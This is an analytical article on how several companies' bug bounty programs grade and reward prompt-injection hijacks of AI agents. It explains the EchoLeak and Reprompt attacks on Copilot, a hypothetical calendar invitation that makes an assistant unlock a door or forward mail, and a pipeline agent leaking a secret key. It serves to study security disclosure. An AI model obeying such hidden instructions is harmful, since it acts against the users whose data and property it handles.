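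The changes to Google's reward rules that drew attention in spring 2026 concerned Android and Chrome. On 5 May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reported that Google had raised its top Android reward, for an attack on the Titan M security chip that needs no action by the victim, from $1 million to $1.5 million. That is 50 times the most a researcher can earn for making Gemini unlock someone's door. Defeating a security chip takes rare skill, while the calendar research needed little more than an invitation. A company has to pay more for flaws that few people can find, so the ratio does not show how Google compares the harm of the two attacks.

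Google also cut some Chrome rewards. It now prefers concise reports that contain little more than the means to reproduce the flaw, because AI tools have made long write-ups easy to produce, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. If the AI program adopts the same standard, researchers will earn the quality bonus mainly for attacks that Google's staff can repeat. Repeating an attack is difficult when a model may follow hidden instructions on one attempt and ignore them on the next.

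## How does Microsoft rate an attack that makes Copilot act for the attacker?

Microsoft sets the reward for an attack on Copilot, its AI assistant, in two steps. It first grades the flaw's severity under its classification for AI systems. It then looks up the reward in a table, based on that grade, the technical type of the flaw and how complete the report is. Two attacks that do the same harm can therefore earn quite different sums. Google's reward table instead sets an amount for each kind of harm. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs a separate program with its own grades.

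### The severity grade

Microsoft grades flaws as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, with Important equivalent to High in most other programs. In the November 2024 version of its AI classification, Microsoft grades a prompt injection Critical or Important if the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. It is Critical if the attack needs no interaction from the victim, and Important if it needs some, such as "one or more clicks". An attack that only influences the output, like version C, gets no grade.

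Microsoft gives data theft and unauthorized actions the same grade, so versions A and B of the calendar attack rank equally. Google, by contrast, pays more for opening the door than for stealing data when the target is a flagship product. Microsoft also doesn't separate minor cases from serious ones within either kind of harm. A shopping list and a medical file both count as "another user's data." Unlocking a door and changing an email signature would rank equally if both counted as privileged actions, but the classification doesn't define that term.

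The grades are guidelines, and Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. It doesn't say how much ease of exploitation can change a grade.

In February 2025, Microsoft began applying a second classification to Copilot, the one it uses for its online services in general (*Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*). It grades a flaw mainly by how sensitive the exposed data is. Microsoft sorts data into four classes, from "Highly Confidential", which includes payment and customer data, down to "Public". For most types of flaw, these classes correspond to the four severity grades.

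The second classification can also separate serious actions from trivial ones. Its closest entry to an agent hijack is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in person's browser send a command the person never intended, with that person's credentials. Microsoft rates a forgery Critical if it can reset any user's credentials in an Azure cloud service, Important if it changes a user's email address and so takes over the account, and Moderate if it makes a minor change, such as adding a personal note.

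If a hidden instruction made Copilot add that same note without a click, the AI classification would rate the flaw Critical, provided Microsoft considered the action privileged. Otherwise, the flaw would fit none of the table's prompt injection rows, which have nothing between Important and a content issue. By analogy with the forged request, it would be Moderate. The program rules refer to both classifications without giving either one priority, so a researcher can't predict the grade of a minor unauthorized action.

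### EchoLeak and Reprompt

Two attacks on Copilot show how the need for a click affects Microsoft's rating. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background material, follow the instructions and send company data to the attacker through an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3, and fixed it on its own servers.

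The Reprompt attack, which the security firm Varonis disclosed in January 2026, affected the consumer version of Copilot. The victim clicked a link that opened the real Copilot site and contained a prompt written by the attacker. Copilot ran the prompt in the victim's logged-in session and could then fetch more instructions from the attacker's server, so it could keep leaking data after the victim closed the chat.

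Reprompt also took the victim's data, but it needed a single click, which makes it Important under Microsoft's classification. That grade is an inference from the published rules, and Microsoft's own rating could differ because it also depends on how easy the attack is to exploit.

CVSS gives the click a similar weight. Version 3.1 of the formula adds a number for impact to a number for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. For EchoLeak the impact part is about 4.7. The exploitability part is a product of several factors, one of which is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim must act. With the first value the exploitability part comes to about 3.9, and with the second to about 2.8. Because EchoLeak crossed from one system into another, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, and it always rounds up:

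- no action by the victim: (4.7 + 3.9) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3, which is Critical
- some action by the victim: (4.7 + 2.8) × 1.08 ≈ 8.2, which is High

So if EchoLeak had required a click and been otherwise identical, it would have dropped one tier on both scales.

It makes sense to grade zero-click attacks as more severe, because an attacker can send one to thousands of people and expect it to work on many of them, however careful they are. When an attack needs a click, some people will refuse, and an employer can train its staff or filter suspicious links. This argument is weaker for a click like the one in Reprompt, where the link led to a real Microsoft address and the usual advice to check where a link goes would not have helped. Microsoft's table nevertheless gives the same grade to everything from one click on a trustworthy link to several deliberate steps. The exclusion that can leave the researcher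 with no reward applies only when the actions become "extensive or unlikely."

EchoLeak worked only if the victim asked Copilot a question. Microsoft still graded it Critical, which suggests that ordinary use of the assistant does not count as interaction. If so, versions A and B of the calendar attack would also be Critical, because the user only asks what is on the calendar. The same should hold for the calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues that took effect only after the user thanked the assistant.

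A confirmation request can also lower an attack's grade. If the home assistant asks "Unlock the front door?" and a distracted user taps yes, the attack now includes a click, so it falls to Important even though the door still opens. The lower grade is defensible because the user had a real chance to stop the attack, but a confirmation that people approve by habit protects them less than the grade implies. More attacks will be zero-click against an agent that reads mail on a schedule, because it acts without being asked. The same hidden instruction could be Critical against that agent and Important against an assistant that waits for a person to open a message.

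The grade affects both the bounty and whether Microsoft discloses the flaw publicly. Microsoft publishes a CVE when customers must act to protect themselves, and also for Critical flaws in its cloud services, according to Microsoft's *Explore multiple researcher recognition opportunities with MSRC* (MSRC is its security response center). EchoLeak qualified under the second rule, since Microsoft fixed it centrally and customers had nothing to install. An Important flaw fixed the same way meets neither condition, so if an attack is graded Important instead of Critical because it needs a single click, customers may never find a public record of the flaw.

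### What the label is worth

After grading a flaw, Microsoft looks up the reward for that grade under one of 14 vulnerability types. The table below shows the rewards for high-quality reports of four types that might cover a hijacked agent, under Microsoft's rules of 7 April 2026. "Inference manipulation" includes prompt injection. "Improper access control" means that a system fails to check whether someone has the right to see or do something.

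| Type of vulnerability | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

The type of flaw affects the reward more than whether the victim has to click. A Critical flaw earns $8,000 as inference manipulation and $30,000 as code injection. Moving from Critical to Important cuts the reward by half for most types and by a third for code injection. An Important code injection, which requires the victim to do something, therefore earns $20,000, two and a half times as much as a Critical inference manipulation, which doesn't. An Important access control failure, at $10,000, also earns more than a Critical prompt injection.

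An attack on an agent often fits several vulnerability types. If a hidden instruction makes Copilot send out somebody's files, the cause is a prompt injection, which belongs under inference manipulation, and the result is information disclosure. If the instruction makes an agent run the attacker's program, the result may be code injection. Microsoft pays the single highest award for which a submission qualifies, so an attack that begins with a prompt can still earn the award for a better-paid type if it qualifies for that type. *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* explains that researchers must name the type of vulnerability in their reports. It is worth describing the flaw by its result when they can demonstrate that result.

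If the home assistant were a Microsoft product covered by these rules, versions A and B would both be Critical but would probably earn different amounts. Version B sends private mail to a stranger, so it should qualify as information disclosure and earn $12,000. Version A opens the front door but discloses nothing, so it would earn $8,000 as inference manipulation unless Microsoft accepted it under another type. Google's rules for flagship products rank the two versions in the opposite order.

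A researcher could argue that version A is also a failure of access control, because the stranger had no right to open the door, and so claim $20,000. Microsoft could answer that the access check worked as designed, since the command came from an assistant with the user's permission. The same answer would apply to the mail attack. If Microsoft accepted the researcher's argument for both attacks, each would earn $20,000. The award for the same break-in can therefore differ by $12,000, depending on whether the hijacked agent is classified as a tricked model or a missing access check.

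One reason to price by type is that the type might reflect the scale of an attack, which the AI grade leaves out. Someone who can run code on a cloud service may reach every customer's data, while a hijacked assistant usually exposes one victim at a time. Code injection in a hosted service may also take rarer skills. But type is a poor measure of scale, because the code might run in an isolated environment that holds one person's files, and an attacker could send an email like EchoLeak's to a whole company.

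The reward also depends on the product, though less predictably. In Microsoft's program for Microsoft 365 Copilot during its 2026 hacking event, a high-quality report of Critical information disclosure earned $8,000, the same as inference manipulation, and Moderate flaws earned nothing. The consumer program paid $12,000 for the same kind of disclosure, even though the work version can reach company mail and documents. An attack like EchoLeak would therefore have earned less at that event than a comparable theft from someone's personal Copilot.

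### Changes since 2023

The consumer program began on 12 October 2023 as a bounty for the AI features of the Bing search engine. Rewards ran from $2,000 to $15,000, and only Important and Critical flaws qualified, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. The program covered inference manipulation, model manipulation (tampering with a model during training) and inferential information disclosure (working out confidential information from a model's answers). A high-quality report of a Critical flaw of any of these three types could earn the top reward.

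Microsoft's current exclusions would probably rule out two of the original examples that ITPro listed, getting around Bing chat's restrictions on its behavior and on the length of a session. A user could get around either restriction without involving or harming anyone else.

When Microsoft introduced its severity rules in August 2023, its description of the grades did not mention clicks. By November 2024, whether Microsoft rated an attack Critical or Important depended on whether it required the victim to interact.

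Microsoft raised the rewards on 19 November 2024 and added ordinary software flaws in January 2025. The program went from three types of flaw to 14, and its top reward was by then $30,000, according to Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*. The new types included common web flaws, such as the forged requests described above. This makes sense because Copilot runs as a web service, and a flaw in its login can expose users as badly as a flaw in its model. But rewards for the AI types have fallen behind. Critical inference manipulation could earn $15,000 in 2023 and earns at most $8,000 in the 2026 tables, while the program's top reward has doubled.

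On 6 February 2025 Microsoft began paying up to $5,000 for Copilot flaws rated Moderate, saying that even these can have significant implications for Copilot's security. The maximum applies to code injection and to deserialization flaws, in which a service processes malicious data as if it were trusted. A Moderate inference manipulation flaw earns $1,000. Microsoft's AI classification has no Moderate grade for prompt injection, so few agent hijacks seem likely to benefit unless Microsoft grades them under its online services rules.

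Microsoft dropped model manipulation from the reward table in September 2025. That December, it began treating all its online services as in scope by default (*Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*, 2025). The boundaries between its programs now matter less, and a researcher who hijacks an assistant without its own bounty page has a better chance of being paid.

In May 2026, while discussing the growing number of vulnerabilities that customers have to patch, Microsoft (2026) said it was not changing its "bug bar", its name for its severity classifications. It said severity still rested on "real-world impact and exploitability".

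In its most recent change, in October 2026, Microsoft stopped grading reports as low, medium or high quality. Its guide defined a low-quality report as one that gave enough information to reproduce the flaw but had no reliable proof of concept. A medium-quality report added a reliable proof of concept with nothing superfluous. A high-quality report also correctly analyzed how the attack worked and what conditions it depended on.

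For reports submitted from 20 October 2026, Microsoft (2026) replaced the three assessments with two, "Complete" and "Not Complete", across its bounty programs. In the Copilot reward table, a Complete report earns what a high-quality report used to earn, and a Not Complete report earns a tenth of that. The lowest award fell from $250 to $100. The next table compares the weakest acceptable reports of a Critical flaw under the old and new rules.

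| Type of vulnerability | Low quality, before 20 October 2026 | Not Complete, since then |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Improper access control | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Information disclosure | $4,000 | $1,200 |
| Inference manipulation | $2,000 | $800 |

Whether a report is Complete now affects the award more than the type of flaw or whether the victim has to click. A Complete report of an Important inference manipulation earns $4,000, more than a Not Complete report of a Critical code injection. Microsoft has also dropped the medium rating for reports, so a report of a Critical inference manipulation that would have earned $5,000 as medium under the old rules will now earn either $8,000 or $800.

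A reliability test affects agent flaws more than most. Microsoft's example of a high-quality report was a bypass of a Windows protection, which behaves the same way each time someone follows the steps, but a hidden instruction may work only one time in four. Under the old definitions, such an attack could easily have failed the reliability test and been rated a low-quality report. If Complete reports must pass the same test, the finder will earn a tenth of the full reward, even though the attack would succeed against about 250 people if sent to 1,000.

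## What must a report show before OpenAI pays for an agent's harmful action?

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 covers AI problems that could cause real harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities. It requires the finder of an agent hijack to reproduce it at least half the time. A hijack that works one time in four may therefore earn nothing from OpenAI, though Microsoft may still pay a small part of its reward for it.

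Bugcrowd hosts the program, which follows the rules of OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty with several additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. It covers products that act for a user or read data as that user, including the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. According to ITPro, every report must show a flaw in the design or implementation of an active product that an attacker could use to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps to fix or reduce it. As at Google, the victim's account must belong to the researcher.

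### Three kinds of agent report

In versions A and B of the calendar attack, an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent, which OpenAI calls third-party prompt injection. OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% requirement only to hijacks.

OpenAI also pays for reports that one of its agents can perform a forbidden action at scale on OpenAI's own website. Opening accounts in bulk is a likely example. The user may have asked the agent to do this, in which case only OpenAI has not authorized it. A single forbidden action would not qualify, even if the researcher could repeat it reliably.

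The remaining kind is any other potentially harmful action by an OpenAI agent, provided that the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI's announcement doesn't define "plausible" or "material". *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples from the program, including agents that get past their permission limits and agents that use a tool without the user properly understanding or confirming the action. If the home assistant asked "Open today's calendar?" and unlocked the front door when the user tapped yes, OpenAI could treat the misleading question as part of the flaw, whereas Microsoft might count the tap as user interaction and lower the grade. It is less clear whether OpenAI would pay if an agent caused harm by its own mistake, since the general conditions mention an attacker.

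Agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. OpenAI accepts reports about these connections but requires testers to obey the outside service's terms. If the home assistant controlled the lock through MCP and the lock's maker banned security testing, a researcher would not be allowed to demonstrate version A on the real service.

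### Which program pays

OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage the reports and may move one between the two programs, depending on its scope and which team is responsible for the problem. According to OpenAI's announcement, flaws that give someone access to features or data beyond their permissions belong in the security program, though Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* lists them under the safety program.

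The choice of program can change the maximum reward more than tenfold.

| | Safety Bug Bounty | Security Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum in March 2026 | $7,500 | $100,000 |
| Maximum since November 2026 | No reported change | $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and $100,000 for exceptional ones, before bonuses |
| Average reward soon after the safety launch | $500, from two rewards | $590.95, over three months |

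A hijack report could arguably go to either the security program or the safety program. In version B, a stranger obtains mail he has no right to read, which sounds like a security flaw. The July 2024 copy of the security rules excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a directly verifiable security impact on a covered service. A mail summary in the stranger's inbox might well meet that test. But OpenAI lists hijacks under the safety program, so it would most likely keep the report there and pay at most $7,500. OpenAI's announcement, unlike Google's and Microsoft's rules, includes no promise to pay the highest award a report qualifies for.

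SecurityWeek reported that the $7,500 maximum goes to reports that describe severe, consistently reproducible problems and recommend steps to fix or reduce them. OpenAI sets each amount at its discretion. Neither SecurityWeek nor Quinn gave amounts for lower tiers, though the forum post lists a $250 minimum.

Under the 2024 security rules, the initial severity rating for most findings came from Bugcrowd's taxonomy. OpenAI could then change the rating based on likelihood or impact, and it promised a detailed explanation for any downgrade. If the safety program works the same way, an attack's success rate could count twice, first in deciding whether the hijack qualifies and then in deciding how severe it is.

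The security program's rewards have grown much faster. Its maximum was $20,000 until March 2025, when OpenAI raised it to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, as it announced in OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI raised the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws and added bonuses that multiply the base reward. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives two of the multipliers, 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The published maximum of $171,925 implies a third multiplier of 1.15 for a researcher at the top of the loyalty scheme:

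- $100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

In another of OpenAI's examples, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure is $30,000 with all three bonus multipliers applied, so OpenAI seems to treat a one-click takeover as critical. Microsoft's AI classification would rate a one-click attack Important.

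Actual payments have differed much less than the maximums. The averages in the table are less than $100 apart, although two rewards are too few to show a pattern. When the forum post appeared, the safety program had rewarded six findings. Its average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum, so nobody had received more in that time. The explanation preferred in the post is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Two others it mentions are that too few researchers knew of the program, or that OpenAI was defining valid reports narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which is right because OpenAI does not publish the reports it accepts and rejects. Large payments were uncommon in the security program too. Before the November increase, researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats, according to Punto Informatico.

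OpenAI pays more for one kind of safety finding. Its private program for biological risks offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which defeats a whole set of safety questions, and may pay smaller amounts for partial success (OpenAI, 2026).

### What does "half the time" mean?

OpenAI's announcement gives the 50% threshold but no number of trials. This matters because a short test can easily give the wrong answer.

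Suppose a researcher sends the home assistant the same malicious invitation ten times, starting afresh each time, and counts how often the door opens. If each trial has the same chance of success *p* and the trials don't affect one another, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials succeed. The chance of passing a ten-trial test is the sum of these probabilities for five to ten successes. The table also shows a test with 50 trials.

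| True success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 | Chance of at least 25 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 10% |
| 50% | 62% | 56% |
| 60% | 83% | 94% |

With ten trials, an attack that works 40% of the time passes more than a third of the time, and one that works 60% of the time fails about one time in six. Fifty trials distinguish the two much more reliably, though no number of trials can reliably settle a case exactly at the threshold.

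Researchers can also repeat the test and submit only their best result. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 75% chance of passing at least one of three ten-trial tests. OpenAI can guard against this by running its own trials, but then a good attack has to pass twice. If the researcher and OpenAI each run ten trials, an attack that works 60% of the time passes both tests only about 70% of the time. Researchers would do better to report the total number of attempts, including failures, and run many more than ten.

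The 50% rule may have exceptions. The forum post quotes a program rule that OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. This conflicts with the announcement and with the condition that every problem be consistently reproducible. Perhaps OpenAI applies the threshold to ordinary hijacks and makes exceptions for severe ones.

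A researcher with a rare but severe attack could meet the fluke condition by running control trials. Suppose the door opens in 2 of 20 trials with the malicious invitation and in none of 200 trials with a harmless one. If the malicious invitation made no difference, the chance that both openings would fall among its 20 trials would be under 1%. The attack works only 10% of the time, but the malicious invitation almost certainly caused the two openings.

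### Easier checks, missed attacks

A reproducible attack is easier to confirm, and its fix is easier to test. If an attack that worked half the time fails ten times in a row after a repair, the repair almost certainly had an effect, because ten failures in a row would otherwise happen only about once in 1,000 sets of ten attempts. If the attack worked only one time in ten, ten failures in a row would happen 35% of the time even if the repair did nothing, so OpenAI would need about 66 consecutive failures to be as sure.

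Running 66 trials is tedious for a person but may be easy for software. Pogorelec describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, where engineers use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If that also works for hijacks, the difficulty of testing is a weak reason to reject an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, but still a good reason to reject one that succeeds once in 10,000.

The threshold also saves staff time on reports that nobody can confirm. Curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty program in January 2026 after a growing number of unreliable reports, some written with AI, according to Clubic. An AI tool can write a convincing account of an attack that never worked, but it is harder to fake an attack that works half the time when staff try it.

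The drawback is that OpenAI may not hear about attacks that rarely work in a single trial but are dangerous when repeated. An attack with success rate *p* works at least once in *n* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 10% success rate, the probability over 20 tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The attacker in the calendar example could send 20 invitations for very little money and needs only one to work.

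For this reason, the forum post argues that the threshold is far too high and that a much lower rate, perhaps even a single success, should be enough. Its example is a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon, a case the program excludes anyway. The argument is weaker for hijacks, because a victim may notice 20 strange invitations and delete them, and OpenAI may detect the pattern. The tries may not be independent either, since an attack that fails because of the victim's settings will probably fail every time against that person. But the attacker can send the invitation to other people and still hijack those whose settings are vulnerable.

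If OpenAI trains its model until an attack works 10% of the time instead of 60%, the attack no longer meets the threshold, so a researcher has little reason to report it. Yet an attacker with 20 independent tries would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, which is higher than the 60% chance a single try had before the training.

The threshold also doesn't account for how much harm each success does. A hijack that leaks a shopping list 60% of the time qualifies if OpenAI considers the list sensitive, but one that unlocks the front door 10% of the time qualifies only if OpenAI makes an exception. Researchers who find the second attack therefore have an incentive to keep improving it until it meets the threshold. That gives OpenAI a better demonstration, but it delays the report and leaves the researcher with a more dangerous attack.

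### How other programs treat unreliable attacks

Other programs rarely state a required success rate, though a few of the vendors that Piao and colleagues surveyed exclude AI flaws because they are hard to reproduce. Google and Microsoft accept hijacks without a numerical threshold but consider reproducibility when judging a report's quality. OpenAI's security program pays a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration, according to Clubic.

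The table estimates what a report of a hijack that works one time in four could lose under each approach, assuming the program confirms the flaw and marks the report down because the hijack is unreliable.

| Program | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | No reward, unless OpenAI makes an exception for high impact |
| OpenAI, security | No 15% bonus |
| Microsoft, Copilot | A Critical prompt injection earns $800 instead of $8,000 |
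| Google, flagship product | A rogue action earns up to $10,000 instead of $20,000 |

Google and Microsoft could apply these deductions even to a researcher who runs 200 trials and reports an exact success rate of 25%. That rate describes the attack far better than two successes would.

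## How do Anthropic and GitHub set severity for their coding agents?

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub want flaws that their staff can reproduce, but neither publishes a minimum success rate. Anthropic treats a flaw differently depending on where in its systems it is. GitHub, which hosts software projects and makes the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, grades a flaw by what an attacker can reach through it. Since July 2026, GitHub has also paid researchers with a strong record three to four times what it pays others for a flaw of the same grade.

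### Anthropic's core and non-core flaws

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its older disclosure program to new reports and sent researchers to its bug bounty. The bounty rules from that day divide flaws into core and non-core. The only amount they list is $100, but Anthropic's use of the non-core label implies a lower reward.

Anthropic treats a GitHub Action vulnerability in the code repositories its bounty program covers as non-core unless the researcher shows that it affects a core asset. GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running automated jobs, such as tests and builds, on a project's code. The rule could refer to the automated jobs in Anthropic's own repositories, the ready-made Action that customers use to run Claude Code in theirs, or both.

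Researchers may find it hard to show an effect on a core asset. A researcher who obtains a credential from one of Anthropic's automated jobs would need to show that it gives access to something important. But Anthropic forbids exploiting a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove it exists, and forbids using data obtained through the flaw. The researcher may have to describe what the credential could do and hope that Anthropic confirms it.

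Anthropic also treats any product in research preview or beta as non-core for the first month after release. OpenAI's security program instead pays a 30% bonus for flaws in recently launched features. Early versions have many flaws and change quickly, so a company might not want to pay full price for problems its engineers are about to find. But people use an agent from its first day, and finding a flaw then can protect more of them than finding it a month later. Under Anthropic's rule, a researcher could wait until the month ends to report a flaw, but someone else might report it first and take the whole reward.

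Anthropic may pay its $100 award for a report that leads only to a new warning in its documentation, or for a flaw that another company fixes in coordination with Anthropic. Both can easily happen with agents, which depend on other companies' tools and on settings that users choose. A researcher who demonstrates a serious leak may receive $100 if Anthropic responds only by warning customers in its documentation not to give an agent a certain kind of access.

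Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, so reworded versions of one attack would probably earn a single reward, as under HackerOne's duplicate rule.

Anthropic handles jailbreaks in a separate program and sets their rewards differently. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak on harmful biological questions, with the amount depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

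### How far CVSS settles the grade

Anthropic's written rules contain no formula for severity. Public records of flaws in Claude Code do include CVSS scores, which depend heavily on the scorer. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives a score of 7.7 (High) under CVSS 4.0 to a flaw that let code escape from Claude Code's sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain it. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25725* lists the same flaw at 10.0 (Critical) under version 3.

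The change in CVSS version explains only part of the gap. In version 3, a flaw can score 10.0 only if the victim does nothing and the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The 7.7 score is for an attack in which the victim plays some passive part and no other system is affected. The two scorers apparently disagreed about what the attack involved. A program that adopted CVSS would still have to decide whether restarting an agent counts as an action by the victim, and whether a sandbox and the computer it runs on are one system or two.

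### GitHub's severity guidelines

GitHub uses its own guidelines instead of CVSS, and at least two of its security engineers must agree on the severity and the reward before it pays. They consider how hard the flaw is to exploit, how much it exposes and what share of users it affects. A flaw that would otherwise be critical can be rated much lower if exploiting it requires the victim to do something.

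GitHub has its own staff review every submission rather than using HackerOne's triage service. It pays for Medium, High and Critical flaws only after fixing them. It doesn't always update the severity shown on HackerOne, so a researcher has to infer the real grade from the payment.

Copies of the guidelines from January 2025 and May 2026 give the same examples for each tier. None of the examples mentions Copilot or agents, but the page for the GitHub Copilot App, a desktop program for managing several coding agents at once, refers researchers to these guidelines. The table matches things a hijacked agent might do with the closest examples in GitHub's *Rewards Structure*. The matches are inferences, and GitHub might grade a particular case differently.

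| What the hijacked agent does | Closest example in the guidelines | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Reads another customer's data in GitHub Actions | Accessing another user's data in that service | Critical |
| Reads sensitive private content in a repository it was not assigned to | Using a job's access token outside its own repository | High |
| Runs the attacker's code on the user's computer, with no action by the user | Code execution in a client app without interaction | High |
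| Runs that code after a small, expected action by the user | Code execution in a client app with minimal interaction | Medium |
| Stars a repository in the user's name | A forged request for a low-risk action | Medium |
| Writes a credential into a log | Credentials leaked in logs | Low |

GitHub's severity ratings can distinguish a trivial unauthorized action from a dangerous one, unlike Google's table. GitHub rates starring a repository Medium and overwriting a customer's repository High. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its rules for online services but not in its AI classification.

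Before assigning a severity tier, GitHub decides whether the agent crossed a boundary. For an agent that works on its own, the November 2026 copy of the Copilot rules puts that boundary around the repository. The Copilot coding agent takes on an issue (a bug report or request posted to a project) and proposes a code change for a person to review. GitHub doesn't reward reports that an issue's text influenced what the agent did inside its own repository. A report qualifies if the agent reached a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or if its change entered a protected part of the project without the required review.

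GitHub applies similar logic to approvals. If Copilot describes a change and the user accepts it, GitHub says the outcome "follows from your decision", even if hidden instructions shaped the suggestion. The finding counts only if the change took effect without the usual confirmation. Microsoft's AI classification would still rate a hijack that needed such a click as Important, while GitHub's rule can make it ineligible.

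GitHub's *Raising the bar* (15 May 2026) explains this as shared responsibility. Users decide which content to trust, so they are generally responsible for prompt injections in material they chose to give an AI tool. This argument works well when a programmer asks an assistant to examine a suspicious project, but it is weaker when an agent automatically reads every new issue, because no one chose to trust the strangers who post them. GitHub leaves room for that case by inviting reports of attacks that bypass a security control without requiring users to trust malicious content.

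This principle also seems to conflict with one of the examples in the guidelines. GitHub rates a flaw as High if it runs code as soon as someone copies a repository to their computer, but it also describes copying a repository as an act of trust. The two are compatible if GitHub pays when its own app runs code unexpectedly but not when Git, the underlying version control tool, runs code as designed. That distinction is less clear for an agent, because it is designed to read a project's files and act on them.

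### Who reported the flaw

For reports submitted on or after 27 July 2026, GitHub replaced its reward ranges with fixed amounts and created a permanent, invitation-only VIP program that pays higher amounts. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* gives the earlier ranges.

| Severity | Public program before | Public program now | VIP program now |
|---|---|---|---|
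| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000+ | $10,000 | $30,000+ |

Every public reward is now at most half of the old minimum, while GitHub pays a selected group of VIPs amounts within the old public ranges. A VIP earns more for a Medium flaw than other researchers do for a High one, and twice as much for a High flaw as they do for a Critical one.

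GitHub said it wanted to cut the noise in a growing queue of reports and make the program more rewarding for serious researchers. TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026) attributes the explanation to security engineer Catherine Cassell. GitHub chose fixed payouts because ranges left researchers uncertain and made extra work for its staff, but it can still add bonuses for exceptional work.

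A researcher qualifies for GitHub's VIP program with one Critical, two High, four Medium or seven Low findings, which would earn $10,000, $10,000, $8,000 and $1,750 respectively at the new public rates. GitHub's earlier criteria required at least $20,000 in earnings and two reports within two years, and meeting them didn't guarantee an invitation.

The argument for paying by track record is that experienced researchers waste less of GitHub's time, and GitHub needs them to keep studying its products. But the payment no longer matches the harm. Someone who finds one Critical flaw in a Copilot agent and never reports another receives $10,000, at least $20,000 less than a VIP would get for the same flaw.

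Researchers whose HackerOne record falls below GitHub's threshold can make at most four submissions while they build up their record. GitHub will probably close an ineligible report as "not applicable", with the usual loss of reputation points. For ordinary flaws, this mostly discourages careless reports. But the eligibility of a report about a hijacked agent can depend on a fine judgment about where the boundary lies, so a newcomer who submits a borderline case risks losing points.

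Since May 2026, GitHub has also sent branded merchandise instead of cash for reports that show no significant security impact but lead it to change its code or documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 for such a report if it leads to a documentation change.

### One leaked secret under both sets of rules

The nearest equivalent to version B of the calendar attack is one that makes an agent leak a secret from a build pipeline, the automated jobs that test and package software. Suppose an agent in a small company's pipeline reads each new issue in the company's public code repository and suggests a fix. The job also holds a secret, the key the company uses to publish releases. A stranger posts an issue containing hidden instructions, and the agent reveals the key in a public comment.

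CVSS 3.1 gives a rough idea of the severity. Because anyone can post an issue, the attacker needs no special access. Adding impact and exploitability, as for EchoLeak, gives three possible scores:

- the agent runs automatically and the stranger learns the key: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which gives 7.5 (High)
- a member of the project has to start the agent: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which gives 6.5 (Medium)
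- the agent runs automatically, and the scorer also counts the false releases that the stranger could publish: 5.177 + 3.887 = 9.064, which gives 9.1 (Critical)

The same leak can thus be rated Medium, High or Critical, depending on who started the agent and whether the scorer considers what the stranger could do next.

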